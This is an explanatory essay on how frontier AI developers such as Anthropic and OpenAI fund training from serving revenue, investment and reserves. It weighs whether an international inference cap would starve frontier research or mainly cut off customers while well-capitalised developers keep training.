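# How revenue from AI services finances frontier training, and what an inference cap would change

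## How developers pay for frontier training, and what an inference cap is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, get most of their income from selling the use of their models. Google and Meta also train large models, but they have advertising income as well. All four need compute, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centers that house them. Income from running finished models for customers, together with money from investors and lenders, pays for the next models.

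An inference cap is a proposed limit on the compute that companies use to run AI models. Customers pay to use these models, and developers can spend that revenue on training, so a cap might also slow the development of new models. The size of this effect would depend on how developers finance training.

### What the compute does

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides a model's life into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text; post-training, in which the developer refines it, for example by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning); and deployment, when users get access to it. The first two stages are training. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training to make its Grok 4 model.

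Inference is running a finished model to produce output. When a student types a question into ChatGPT, for example, chips in a data center compute the answer. Each answer uses chip time and electricity, so the cost of inference grows with use. Training a model costs the same whether it ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million.

Serving, or external inference, is inference done for outside customers. For example, an insurer buys serving when it pays Anthropic by the amount of text to have Claude summarize each incoming claim. Answering people who use a chatbot for free is also serving, though it brings in no fee.

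Internal inference is inference that a developer runs for itself. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1. Such a run uses chips in much the same way as serving a paying customer, but the output goes into a training set.

Research compute is the compute a developer uses for experiments, data generation and training runs, as opposed to serving. The run that produces a released model is only one part of it. To find out which of two training recipes works better, a team may train dozens of small models with each before committing a large data center to the better recipe for months. All of these runs count as research compute, even if the team deletes the small models afterwards. The o1 runs count too, so research compute and internal inference overlap.

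### Where a dollar of revenue goes

The research group Epoch AI has reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 accounts from press reports. Revenue was about $4.5 billion. Dividing each item in the accounts by that figure gives its amount per dollar of revenue.

For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on compute for serving. Epoch AI derives this figure from a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the service) of 40 percent. The remaining 40 cents are the serving surplus, or revenue minus the compute cost of serving. Staff, sales and everything else except research compute cost 64 cents, 24 cents more than the surplus. Research compute cost another 91 cents. In total, Anthropic spent about $2.16 for every dollar it earned, so $1.16 had to come from somewhere other than customers.

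Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on second-hand reports of projections made near the end of the year. It also counts pay in shares as an expense, so the cash gap may have been smaller. The 2025 figures are also a poor guide to the present. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the prospectus Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public. Other developers are further from covering their costs. Z.ai, a Chinese company, spent $11 to $12 for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from Z.ai's listing documents.

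The order of the items above is a convention. Putting research compute first would be just as valid, and would suggest that customers paid for most of the training while investors paid the salaries. Money from different sources is interchangeable, so "who paid for training?" has no single answer. A better question is how much training a developer would give up if one source of money shrank.

The coverage ratio is the serving surplus divided by spending on research compute. For Anthropic in 2025 it was 0.40 / 0.91, or about 0.44, so the surplus from customers would have paid for 44 percent of the research compute if none of it had gone to staff pay. Companies do not usually publish this ratio. Anthropic does publish its revenue divided by its total compute and infrastructure expense, but the market research firm Sacra points out that this expense includes spending beyond serving customers.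 The figure therefore does not establish a gross margin or a coverage ratio.

### The budget identity

Over any period, the cash a company spends equals the cash it takes in plus whatever it draws from its savings. For a developer, that means

revenue + cash drawn from reserves + new equity + new debt or leases = compute cost of serving + staff, sales and other costs + research compute.

Moving everything except research compute to the left gives the budget identity:

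**training budget = serving surplus + cash drawn from reserves + new equity + new debt or leases − staff, sales and other costs.**

The training budget here is all spending on research compute in the period, not only the final training run. If every expense is treated as cash, Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, in billions of dollars, give the identity 4.1 = 1.8 + 5.2 − 2.9, where 5.2 is the sum of reserves, equity, debt and leases.

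The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for every developer in every year, but it cannot settle what a cap would do. A billion-dollar fall in the serving surplus reduces the training budget by a billion dollars only if nothing else changes. A developer might instead sell more shares, run down its savings or cut its sales force. Most of the disagreement about inference caps is over which of these would happen.

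The terms depend on different things. The serving surplus depends on present revenue, so it changes as soon as customers buy less. Part of the cost of staff and sales also depends on present revenue. Commissions to resellers fall when sales fall, but salaries continue until the company dismisses people.

New equity, money from selling new shares, depends on forecasts because buyers pay for profits they expect years from now. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus from two days before the debut, lists 825 million shares on offer, including about 24 million from existing holders, for which Anthropic would receive nothing.

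New debt and leases also depend on forecasts, but lenders, unlike shareholders, mainly care whether future revenue will cover the payments. Sometimes they also have a backstop, a promise by a stronger company to cover their losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying. A data center lease gives a developer compute now in return for payments later, so it adds to this year's training budget and reduces later ones. A compute commitment, a contract to pay for future compute, works in much the same way and often binds the developer whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully counts $630 billion of such deals in Anthropic's first prospectus, 70 percent of them non-cancellable. The customers whose payments are meant to cover these deals can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

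Reserves do not depend on current revenue or current forecasts. According to Tully, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, and a bad month for sales would not have changed what that money could buy. But investors supplied most reserves based on earlier forecasts, and a developer can spend them only once. Companies such as Google and Meta can use advertising profits in the same way, and those profits come in every quarter.

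Current revenue also helps finance training indirectly, because investors use it to make forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, they follow the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand. A dollar of serving revenue can therefore add to the training budget both as surplus and by attracting investment. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue and the investment it attracts buy more compute, and more compute makes better AI. A cap on serving would weaken this loop by limiting revenue.

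### Annualized revenue and its pitfalls

Annualized revenue, also called run rate, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts a run rate of $65 billion, a figure that circulated in the summer of 2026, to monthly revenue. Anthropic was taking in about $5.4 billion a month but had not yet received $65 billion.

When a company is growing this fast, its annualized run rate far exceeds its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to an amended filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Multiplying that by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion. Sacra's figures imply revenue of only about $35 billion over the twelve months to the end of September (the largest customers brought in $26.1 billion,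 or 74 percent of the total). The $68 billion would underestimate the following year's revenue if growth continued, and overestimate it if customers left or a government limited what they could buy. A run rate from before an inference cap therefore assumes, in effect, that there will be no cap.

Many run rates also reach the public through leaks, with vague dates. For this reason, You and Bye, who track run rates closely, warn against taking their own growth calculations literally. Run rates also don't include costs, so two developers with the same run rate can have very different serving surpluses.

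The two largest sellers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also count revenue differently when big cloud companies resell access to their models and keep a cut. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic's method lets it record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI has recorded only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

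The difference between the companies' accounting methods is large enough to mislead. In September 2026 news outlets reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, but the figure under OpenAI's usual method was $50 billion. People familiar with the matter told Mills that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Sums across the companies have the same problem. As You and Bye acknowledge in a note, their combined run rate of $105 billion for August 2026 adds an Anthropic figure that includes the cloud providers' cut to an OpenAI figure that leaves it out.

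To see the effect on the budget identity, suppose, with invented numbers, that the cloud provider keeps $20 of the $100 and that serving the customer costs the developer $40 in compute. Under Anthropic's method, revenue is $100, the serving surplus is $60, and the $20 counts under "sales and other costs". Under OpenAI's method, revenue is $80 and the surplus is $40, with no further cost to subtract. Either way the developer has $40 left for research, but the coverage ratio is 50% higher under Anthropic's method. Anyone comparing the two companies' ratios has to correct for this first.

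### What an inference cap would limit

An inference cap is a proposal, not law. The best-known rules that refer to compute are based on the amount used in training, and Ord lists three. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A Biden administration executive order, since rescinded, made companies report on models above 10^26. California's AI safety law uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold to decide which firms must meet its transparency rules. Crossing these thresholds triggers duties, whereas an inference cap would set a binding limit on use. The version discussed here would come from an international agreement.

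An inference cap could take three main forms. For example, a developer might have 100 units of compute and use 50 for serving users, 20 for internal inference and 30 for the rest of its research.

A serving-only cap limits only the inference a developer provides to outside customers. With a ceiling of 30 units, the developer must withdraw 20 units from its customers, but it may use them for research if it can afford to keep them. Unless otherwise qualified, "inference cap" means a serving-only cap.

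An all-inference cap counts internal inference too. The same developer uses 70 units for inference of both kinds, so a ceiling of 40 makes it choose between its customers and its own researchers. Such a cap reaches into training directly. In reinforcement learning a model has to produce attempts at a task before the developer can reward the good ones, and producing attempts is inference. (How cleanly an inspector could separate the two is a difficulty of its own.)

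A total-compute cap covers training and inference together. Under a ceiling of 80 units, the developer has to give up 20, which it can take from serving, research or both. It has no uncapped use to move those chips to. Inspectors would only need to measure how much compute the company runs, without distinguishing training from inference.

A cap in any form has no effect until developers would otherwise exceed it. If use multiplies every year, a cap that looks generous when governments sign the agreement can severely restrict developers soon after. If the cap limits chips or electricity, more efficient chips and models loosen it, because developers can serve more customers with the same allowance.

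A cap on serving would affect the quality of answers as well as their number. Models such as o1 perform better when they spend more compute on each question. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. A developer under a cap would therefore have to choose between giving many quick answers and fewer good ones, and between serving customers who pay little and those who pay a lot.

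That choice is one reason why the effect on revenue is hard to predict. A cap limits how much a developer can serve, but not the price it can charge. If customers bid up the price of scarce serving, a developer might sell less and still keep most of its surplus. If they switch to alternatives, the surplus shrinks, and investors who had counted on years of growth may pay less for new shares at the same time. In either case, a developer with large reserves or a rich parent company could keep training for a while, perhaps using chips that would otherwise sit idle.

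An inference cap might leave frontier research short of money, or it might take AI services away from customers while the developers with the most capital continue training much as before.

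## The case that an inference cap would starve frontier research

If an inference cap left a developer with fewer answers to sell, the developer might earn less. Investors would then lower their forecasts, and the next training run would be smaller or come later.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from pieces that several writers have published, often in passing.

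### Who comes close to making the argument

The closest published statement of this argument is a footnote in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the tools governments could use. The essay criticises a flat tax on AI use because risks such as catastrophic misuse come mostly from more capable models, which a tax on use does not address. The author concedes in the footnote that the tax would still slow progress indirectly by reducing revenue, since revenue, investment and research feed one another. They consider this a poor way to slow progress and would rather limit research compute itself.

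Economists have modelled the loop without reference to a cap. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, investment pays for compute, compute enables automation, and automation raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and point out that it also works for a single company, with revenue in place of national output. They write that the effects at that scale are "self-evidently already occurring".

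Some of the people who most want a slowdown propose the reverse of an inference cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend at least about 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers. They would keep earning money while their research compute shrank. The same group has a model, which You and Bye mention, that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research, but the group's policy proposal does not rely on lost revenue to slow development.

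A boycott comes closer to the idea. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has lost faith in government action, calls for a public boycott as a last resort while developers lack a plan for the risks. A boycott and a cap both reduce inference, but a boycott tends to lower prices because it leaves developers with spare capacity, while a cap tends to raise them because buyers want more than developers may sell. For the same drop in use, a boycott would therefore do more damage to a developer's finances.

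### From better models to more compute and back

Better models bring in revenue quickly. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One explanation You and Bye consider is that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Falling behind rivals can also slow growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its own standards, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to a rough patch in the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. Customers can switch suppliers easily. Makers of AI gadgets told the writer Cory Doctorow that they had designed their products to switch chatbots at the click of a mouse (*How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*,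 2026).

Some revenue growth does not depend on new models. You and Bye expect that if progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models. A cap on serving would reduce this growth too, so it would limit revenue more broadly than a halt to training would.

Revenue then attracts capital. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to the accounts reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so outside money had to fill the gap. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in late May 2026, during a half-year in which its revenue was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, as Tully notes. The case that a cap would starve research depends heavily on how far investors would retreat if the forecasts fell.

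Developers use capital to rent compute. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew faster, about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025, for an xAI data center and part of another.

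A cap could make compute cheaper, which would offset some of the revenue lost to research. A comment on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a slump would mostly hurt cloud companies, which would be left with too many chips. Compute would then become cheap, and AI developers might end up about as well off as before. The rental price of chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. A cap that reduced this demand would let each research dollar buy more chip time. Over a longer period the effect might reverse, because chipmakers improve their products partly through practice and large volumes, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out. Years of weak demand would therefore slow the improvement of chips.

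Developers complete the loop by using compute to produce better models, both in the large final runs and in the experiments that show researchers what to put into them. One estimate, for one company in one year, put final runs at only about 10 percent of research compute. A developer that lost a third of its budget could therefore still do its next big run by cutting experiments, but it would know less about how to make that run succeed.

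Cunningham and colleagues give a way to measure the whole loop. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent, and multiply the links together. For the part of the loop that passes through training compute:

**strength of the loop = (% more revenue per 1% more capability) × (% more new compute per 1% more revenue) × (% more capability per 1% more compute)**

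They assume that the middle term equals 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 2 and the last is 0.3, so the strength of the loop is 0.6. If a cap halves the extra revenue that a better model brings, the strength falls to 0.3. If developers can neither serve more people nor charge more for better answers, it falls to zero.

The same model contains a loop that does not depend on revenue from customers. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn make AI better. A serving-only cap would leave this loop intact. In the model's rough calibration, the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. For that, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, but the increase since coding agents arrived has been around 9 percent. If that is right, progress would gradually slow once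 developers could no longer buy more compute and hire more people, as the starvation case predicts. But the same estimates show the 9 percent figure rising. The stronger the loop becomes, the less a government can slow AI research by cutting developers' revenue from customers.

### Why a cap at today's level would bite

A cap at today's level of use would take access from nobody on the first day, but developers have planned, borrowed and signed contracts on the assumption that use will multiply. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data center capacity will be in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

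Suppose a developer plans to quadruple its compute every year and keep the same share for serving. A cap at today's level would allow a quarter of its planned serving after one year and a sixteenth after two. Efficiency gains would keep the gap from widening only if they were also nearly fourfold a year.

By Tully's count, Anthropic has $441 billion in compute deals that it cannot cancel, about six and a half years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The payments are spread over several years and are manageable if revenue multiplies in that time. If a cap held revenue near its present level, they would take up money that Anthropic now spends on research, even if no customers left.

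Shareholders have also bet on growth. Before the listing, observers expected a valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, or about 27 to 30 times annualized revenue. Buyers at that price were counting on the company to grow much larger, and an agreement that ruled out most of that growth would make the next share sale much harder.

Anthropic would not run out of money at once. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed its prospectus. These figures help both sides. Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money, which suggests that customers have been paying most of its bills. But the reserve would also cover nearly six years of compute at the second-quarter 2026 rate of $5.6 billion a quarter. The contracts will push spending far above that rate, so the reserve would run out much sooner, but it would still pay for at least one more generation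 of models.

Doctorow argues that serving doesn't pay for anything, because AI companies lose money on every new customer and every use, and that a halt to development would rescue them from a race they cannot afford. If serving did lose money, an inference cap would reduce the companies' losses and leave them more to spend on research. But Anthropic's prospectus, published about six weeks after Doctorow's essay, suggests that Anthropic does not lose money on serving. In the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, including compute for purposes other than serving. Doctorow objects to companies that measure profit by their own rules, but this comparison uses only sales and compute bills. It somewhat overstates Anthropic's margin, because the revenue figure includes the cut that cloud resellers keep.

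Doctorow is right about people who use chatbots for free. In *bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt*, a forum discussion of a campaign against OpenAI, one commenter asks whether giving up the free version would hurt the company at all. It would save OpenAI the cost of answering those users, but investors might lose trust as the number of users fell. A developer under a cap would face the same tradeoff if it turned away free users first. Its serving surplus could rise in the first year, but its pitch to investors would be somewhat weaker. A modest cap might therefore barely reduce the research budget of a company with many free users.

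A cap could also slow research by weakening the race that Doctorow describes. A developer now has to keep training because customers leave for any rival with a better model. If every developer had reached its cap and buyers were waiting, a company that fell slightly behind could replace the customers it lost, so it would have less reason to spend on research even if it had the money. But customers would pay most for the best model, so a developer could earn more from its limited allowance by improving its model. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company with that plan is likely to cut almost anything else before research.

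### Whether lost funding would make AI safer

Some supporters of a cap would welcome the loss of funding because large training runs would happen less often. Safety researchers would have more time to study each generation of models before the next one arrived, and governments would have more time to write rules. The AI Futures Project expects its own proposals to have similar benefits, since more time at the dangerous stage increases the total effort that goes into safety.

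The value of the extra time depends on when it comes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a "critical window", when AI is close enough to dangerous abilities for safety work to be most useful but is not yet dangerous. A funding squeeze would start when revenue fell short of plans, whether or not AI was near that window. If governments lifted the cap before the window opened, developers could use the better chips and algorithms that had appeared in the meantime, and progress would jump. The AI Futures Project has a related worry about its own plan, which is that fixed limits on research compute gain most of their time at relatively low capability levels. The group wants that time later, when AI systems are smart enough to help with safety research.

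Supporters of a squeeze can reply that a long cap would avoid much of the jump, because weak demand for chips would also slow hardware improvement. They can add that nobody knows where the window lies, so braking too early is better than braking too late. The first reply holds only if the cap lasts for years, which would require governments to resist companies and customers who want it lifted.

A more direct objection is that safety research comes out of the same budget. Some safety work needs a lot of compute, for experiments or for monitoring models while they run. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If a company presents itself that way to investors in a boom, it may find safety work easy to cut when money is short.

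A proportional cut to safety compute would do less harm than it seems. If a developer halves its compute for safety along with the rest of its research compute, and its progress then takes twice as long, it will have used as much compute on safety by the next level of capability as it would have otherwise. Its safety researchers will also have had twice as long to think. The harm comes if managers cut safety more deeply than other research, which a rule could prevent. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their compute, eventually about 25 percent, to safety research that they publish. To use invented numbers, a developer that gives 5 of its 100 units of compute to safety would have to give 15 at the 25 percent minimum, even after its total fell to 60. But governments could adopt this rule without capping inference.

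A poorer developer might also cut corners, for example by testing a new model for two weeks instead of two months because it needs the income. Supporters of a cap reply that rich developers are in a hurry too, and that a company already selling all the inference the cap permits gains less from an early release. Both sides are guessing how managers would behave, because OpenAI and Anthropic have grown rapidly almost without interruption since 2023.

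Under a cap, a developer might also turn to armies and governments for money. A defence ministry could pay for training through a research grant, which would not count as inference, or negotiators might exempt military use from the cap. Depending on military money could expose the developer to pressure to build weapons or keep its work secret. Supporters of a cap would answer that the agreement could cover military use and require governments to disclose their grants, but this would be hard to enforce because states guard military research closely. Supporters could also argue that a government paying for the work has more power to demand safety, but this helps only if the government cares more about safety than about staying ahead of other countries.

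With less revenue to gain from a public release, a developer might also keep its best models for its own research while outsiders went on testing older ones. Safety advocates have been asking for the opposite. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would limit the gap between the models that employees use and those that the public can use, partly on the argument that people understand AI better when they can try it. But a cap might also encourage release, because a developer that can sell only so much inference earns most by selling its best model at a high price. Fewer people would then test the model, but they would be testing the newest one. In either case, auditors with access to a company's internal systems could examine its unreleased models.

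The politics of a funding crisis are uncertain too. According to *Bubble Politics*, an essay about a possible bust in AI investment, the core spending on AI progress would survive, but the debate on AI policy could go off course because many experts owe their credibility to having predicted fast progress. One counterargument is that companies short of money would have less to spend on lobbying, which would make strict rules easier to pass. Unlike an ordinary bust, a slump caused by a cap would not discredit the experts' forecasts, because everyone would know that governments had caused it. But governments would then be an obvious target for anyone who had lost money.

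These objections don't show that a loss of funding would make AI more dangerous overall. They do show that the benefit of such a loss depends on how long it lasts and what developers cut first, neither of which an inference cap controls.

### What the case needs to be true

The argument that a cap would starve research rests on four factual claims:

- Revenue from serving pays for much of the research bill. If parent companies or reserves can pay instead, a fall in the serving surplus matters little.
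- New capital follows forecasts of revenue, and investors and lenders would lower their forecasts because of a cap. If they expected governments to lift it soon, or had a backstop, they might keep paying.
- Developers could not make up for lost volume by raising prices. If customers paid twice as much for half the inference, revenue would stay the same while the compute cost of serving fell by half.
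- Chips that developers take off serving do not simply move to research. If they did, researchers could end up with more compute than before, even as their company's income fell.

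## The case that users would lose out while rich developers keep training

Some argue that a cap would hurt the public without giving governments the slowdown they wanted. Customers would lose access as soon as the cap began to restrict use, while developers with reserves, willing investors or a profitable parent company would train much as before. The opposing argument, that a cap would leave research short of money, assumes that developers cannot do without their customers' money.

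This version of the argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it have been published. In an August 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Campbell Hutcheson uses Anthropic's buildout to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Hutcheson was writing about a world without a cap, where revenue was multiplying, so the conclusion does not carry over directly to a world with one. The AI Futures Project would restrict research compute and wants companies to spend most of their compute on customers.

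### Who would lose access first

A developer that had to cut its serving would probably start with the users who bring in the least. About 5 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid for it in 2025, and OpenAI spent $3.9 billion that year on inference for the free users, or less than five dollars each. These figures come from The Information, as cited by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, an article on Chinese AI companies. If OpenAI dropped all its free users, some 850 million people would have to pay or stop using ChatGPT. The company would also lose some of the income from the advertisements it began showing in ChatGPT in February 2026. That income was running at $1 billion a year by August, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so free users probably still cost the company more than they bring in.

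Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and under an inference cap the small ones would be at risk of losing access. Rijo reports, from Anthropic's amended prospectus, that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 of those brought in at least $10 million. The largest customers account for about three quarters of revenue, so Anthropic could turn away many small ones and keep most of its income.

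Newcomers could lose out even under a cap set at today's level. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending roughly nine times as much. If total use could not grow, a school or clinic that adopted Claude late would have to compete for capacity with companies that had already built it into their software.

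How much customers lost would depend on whom the cap covered. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any company with suitable chips can serve them. Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 and also sold access to the model through the online marketplace OpenRouter. Twelve competitors were serving the model a day later, and 26 within three weeks. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, but total use of the model rose by 17 percent, according to 张's account of an Epoch AI report.

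If the cap applied only to a few named frontier developers, people who lost access to Claude or ChatGPT could switch to hosts like these. They would get a somewhat different product, and the named companies would lose the sale. A cap on every host would remove this option, but governments would have to inspect dozens of small operators as well as a few large ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have saved

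Anthropic depends on AI sales, but at the end of June 2026 only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash among non-bank companies, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at Anthropic, while Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand. Both used the October prospectus, whose financial statements ended on June 30, so both figures are probably for that date. Mowshowitz's figure may also include $9 billion in securities that Anthropic did not plan to sell within a year. The lower figure is safer because Tully specifies what it covers.

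The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News, and most of it went to Anthropic. The shares were priced at $83, above the expected range, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The prospectus filed the day before offered 825 million shares and gave the banks running the sale an option on 123.75 million more. At $83 these come to $78.7 billion, so either the sale grew a little after that filing or the total includes shares sold separately. If existing shareholders sold as many shares as planned, they received about $2 billion, and Anthropic would have received somewhat less than $80 billion after the banks' fees.

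Adding the $122 billion brings the total to roughly $200 billion, not counting what the company earned or spent after June. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about a twentieth of that reserve, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year.

Anthropic could also cut some of that spending quickly. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term commitments. According to the prospectus, this compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A developer that had to serve fewer customers could let these more expensive deals lapse first.

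The long contracts are harder to escape. By November Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion, including $121 billion due to Google's cloud business. Nearly all of the total is for compute and infrastructure, spread over about two decades, and the reserve would cover less than a quarter of it. Anthropic could therefore keep training for some years without sales growth, but it could not also pay for everything it has ordered.

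OpenAI has a smaller financial cushion. It had not gone public by early December 2026, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and investor documents. Its largest recent source of cash was a $122 billion funding round in March, described in a Global Neighbours article on AI investment in China. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The March round would cover less than three years at that pace, even if investors had handed over all the money at once.

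OpenAI's operating loss is larger than its cash burn might suggest. In the third quarter it lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, or $13.5 billion including $2.6 billion of pay in shares. An operating loss is not the same as cash leaving the company, and pay in shares uses no cash (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). The business is improving in one respect, as its loss per dollar of revenue, excluding pay in shares, fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

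Customers paid for slightly less than half of OpenAI's third-quarter costs, so the company has already shown that it can do research mostly on outside funding. But it has to keep raising more. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion while facing $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030. That $20 billion would cover less than half a year of cash burn at the 2026 rate. Of the two companies, OpenAI would be in trouble much sooner if a cap stopped its growth.

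### Developers with another business

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta can pay for training with advertising revenue. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. The argument that rich developers would keep training relies heavily on these companies because none of them needs chatbot subscriptions to stay in business.

Free cash flow is the money a company has left when capital expenditure is subtracted from operating cash flow. Operating cash flow is the cash the business generates before it invests anything, and capital expenditure is what it spends on property and equipment, including chips and data centers. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using their filings since 2023. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about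 23 percent. On those trends, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow. Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year.

Epoch AI presents these dates as simple extrapolations, and the combined date shifts by about a quarter depending on where the trend line starts. The comparison also leaves out new finance leases, so it understates how much the companies have committed to spend.

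Later reports suggest that the money ran short sooner. The five companies' free cash flow fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. They made up for it with debt, raising a net $163 billion in those six months, against $90 billion in all of 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow was $1.2 billion over the twelve months to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. In October, the outlet's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Both went negative before the dates on Epoch AI's trend.

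All five companies were still profitable in June, and most held large cash reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. They pay for a data center up front, but its cost reduces their profits gradually, over the years they use it.

A serving cap might even relieve the squeeze. Much of the new capacity is for customers, including those of cloud businesses, and a company that is not allowed to serve more of them needs fewer new data centers. Amazon's operating cash flow for the year to March was $148.5 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's annual compute bill at the third-quarter rate. A conglomerate of this size that stopped building for customers could pay for a frontier developer's compute with about a quarter of its operating cash, though it would first have to pay for the chips and buildings it had already ordered.

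The weakness in this picture is that the other businesses are not entirely separate from AI, since part of their income ultimately comes from other developers' AI customers. Anthropic pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's data centers. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that the deal runs to May 2029 but that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If a cap left Anthropic with more compute than it could use, SpaceX could lose that income within three months, and xAI's parent company would have less money. Alphabet has the same problem on a larger scale, since Anthropic also rents from it and owes it $121 billion.

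Advertising revenue is safer from a cap, but only if negotiators define serving narrowly. Google and Meta use AI models to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and Google also puts AI-written answers in its search results. A cap on all inference for the public would therefore affect the advertising profits that could otherwise pay for training, while a cap on only chatbots and models sold to other companies would leave most of those profits untouched.

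### Chinese developers

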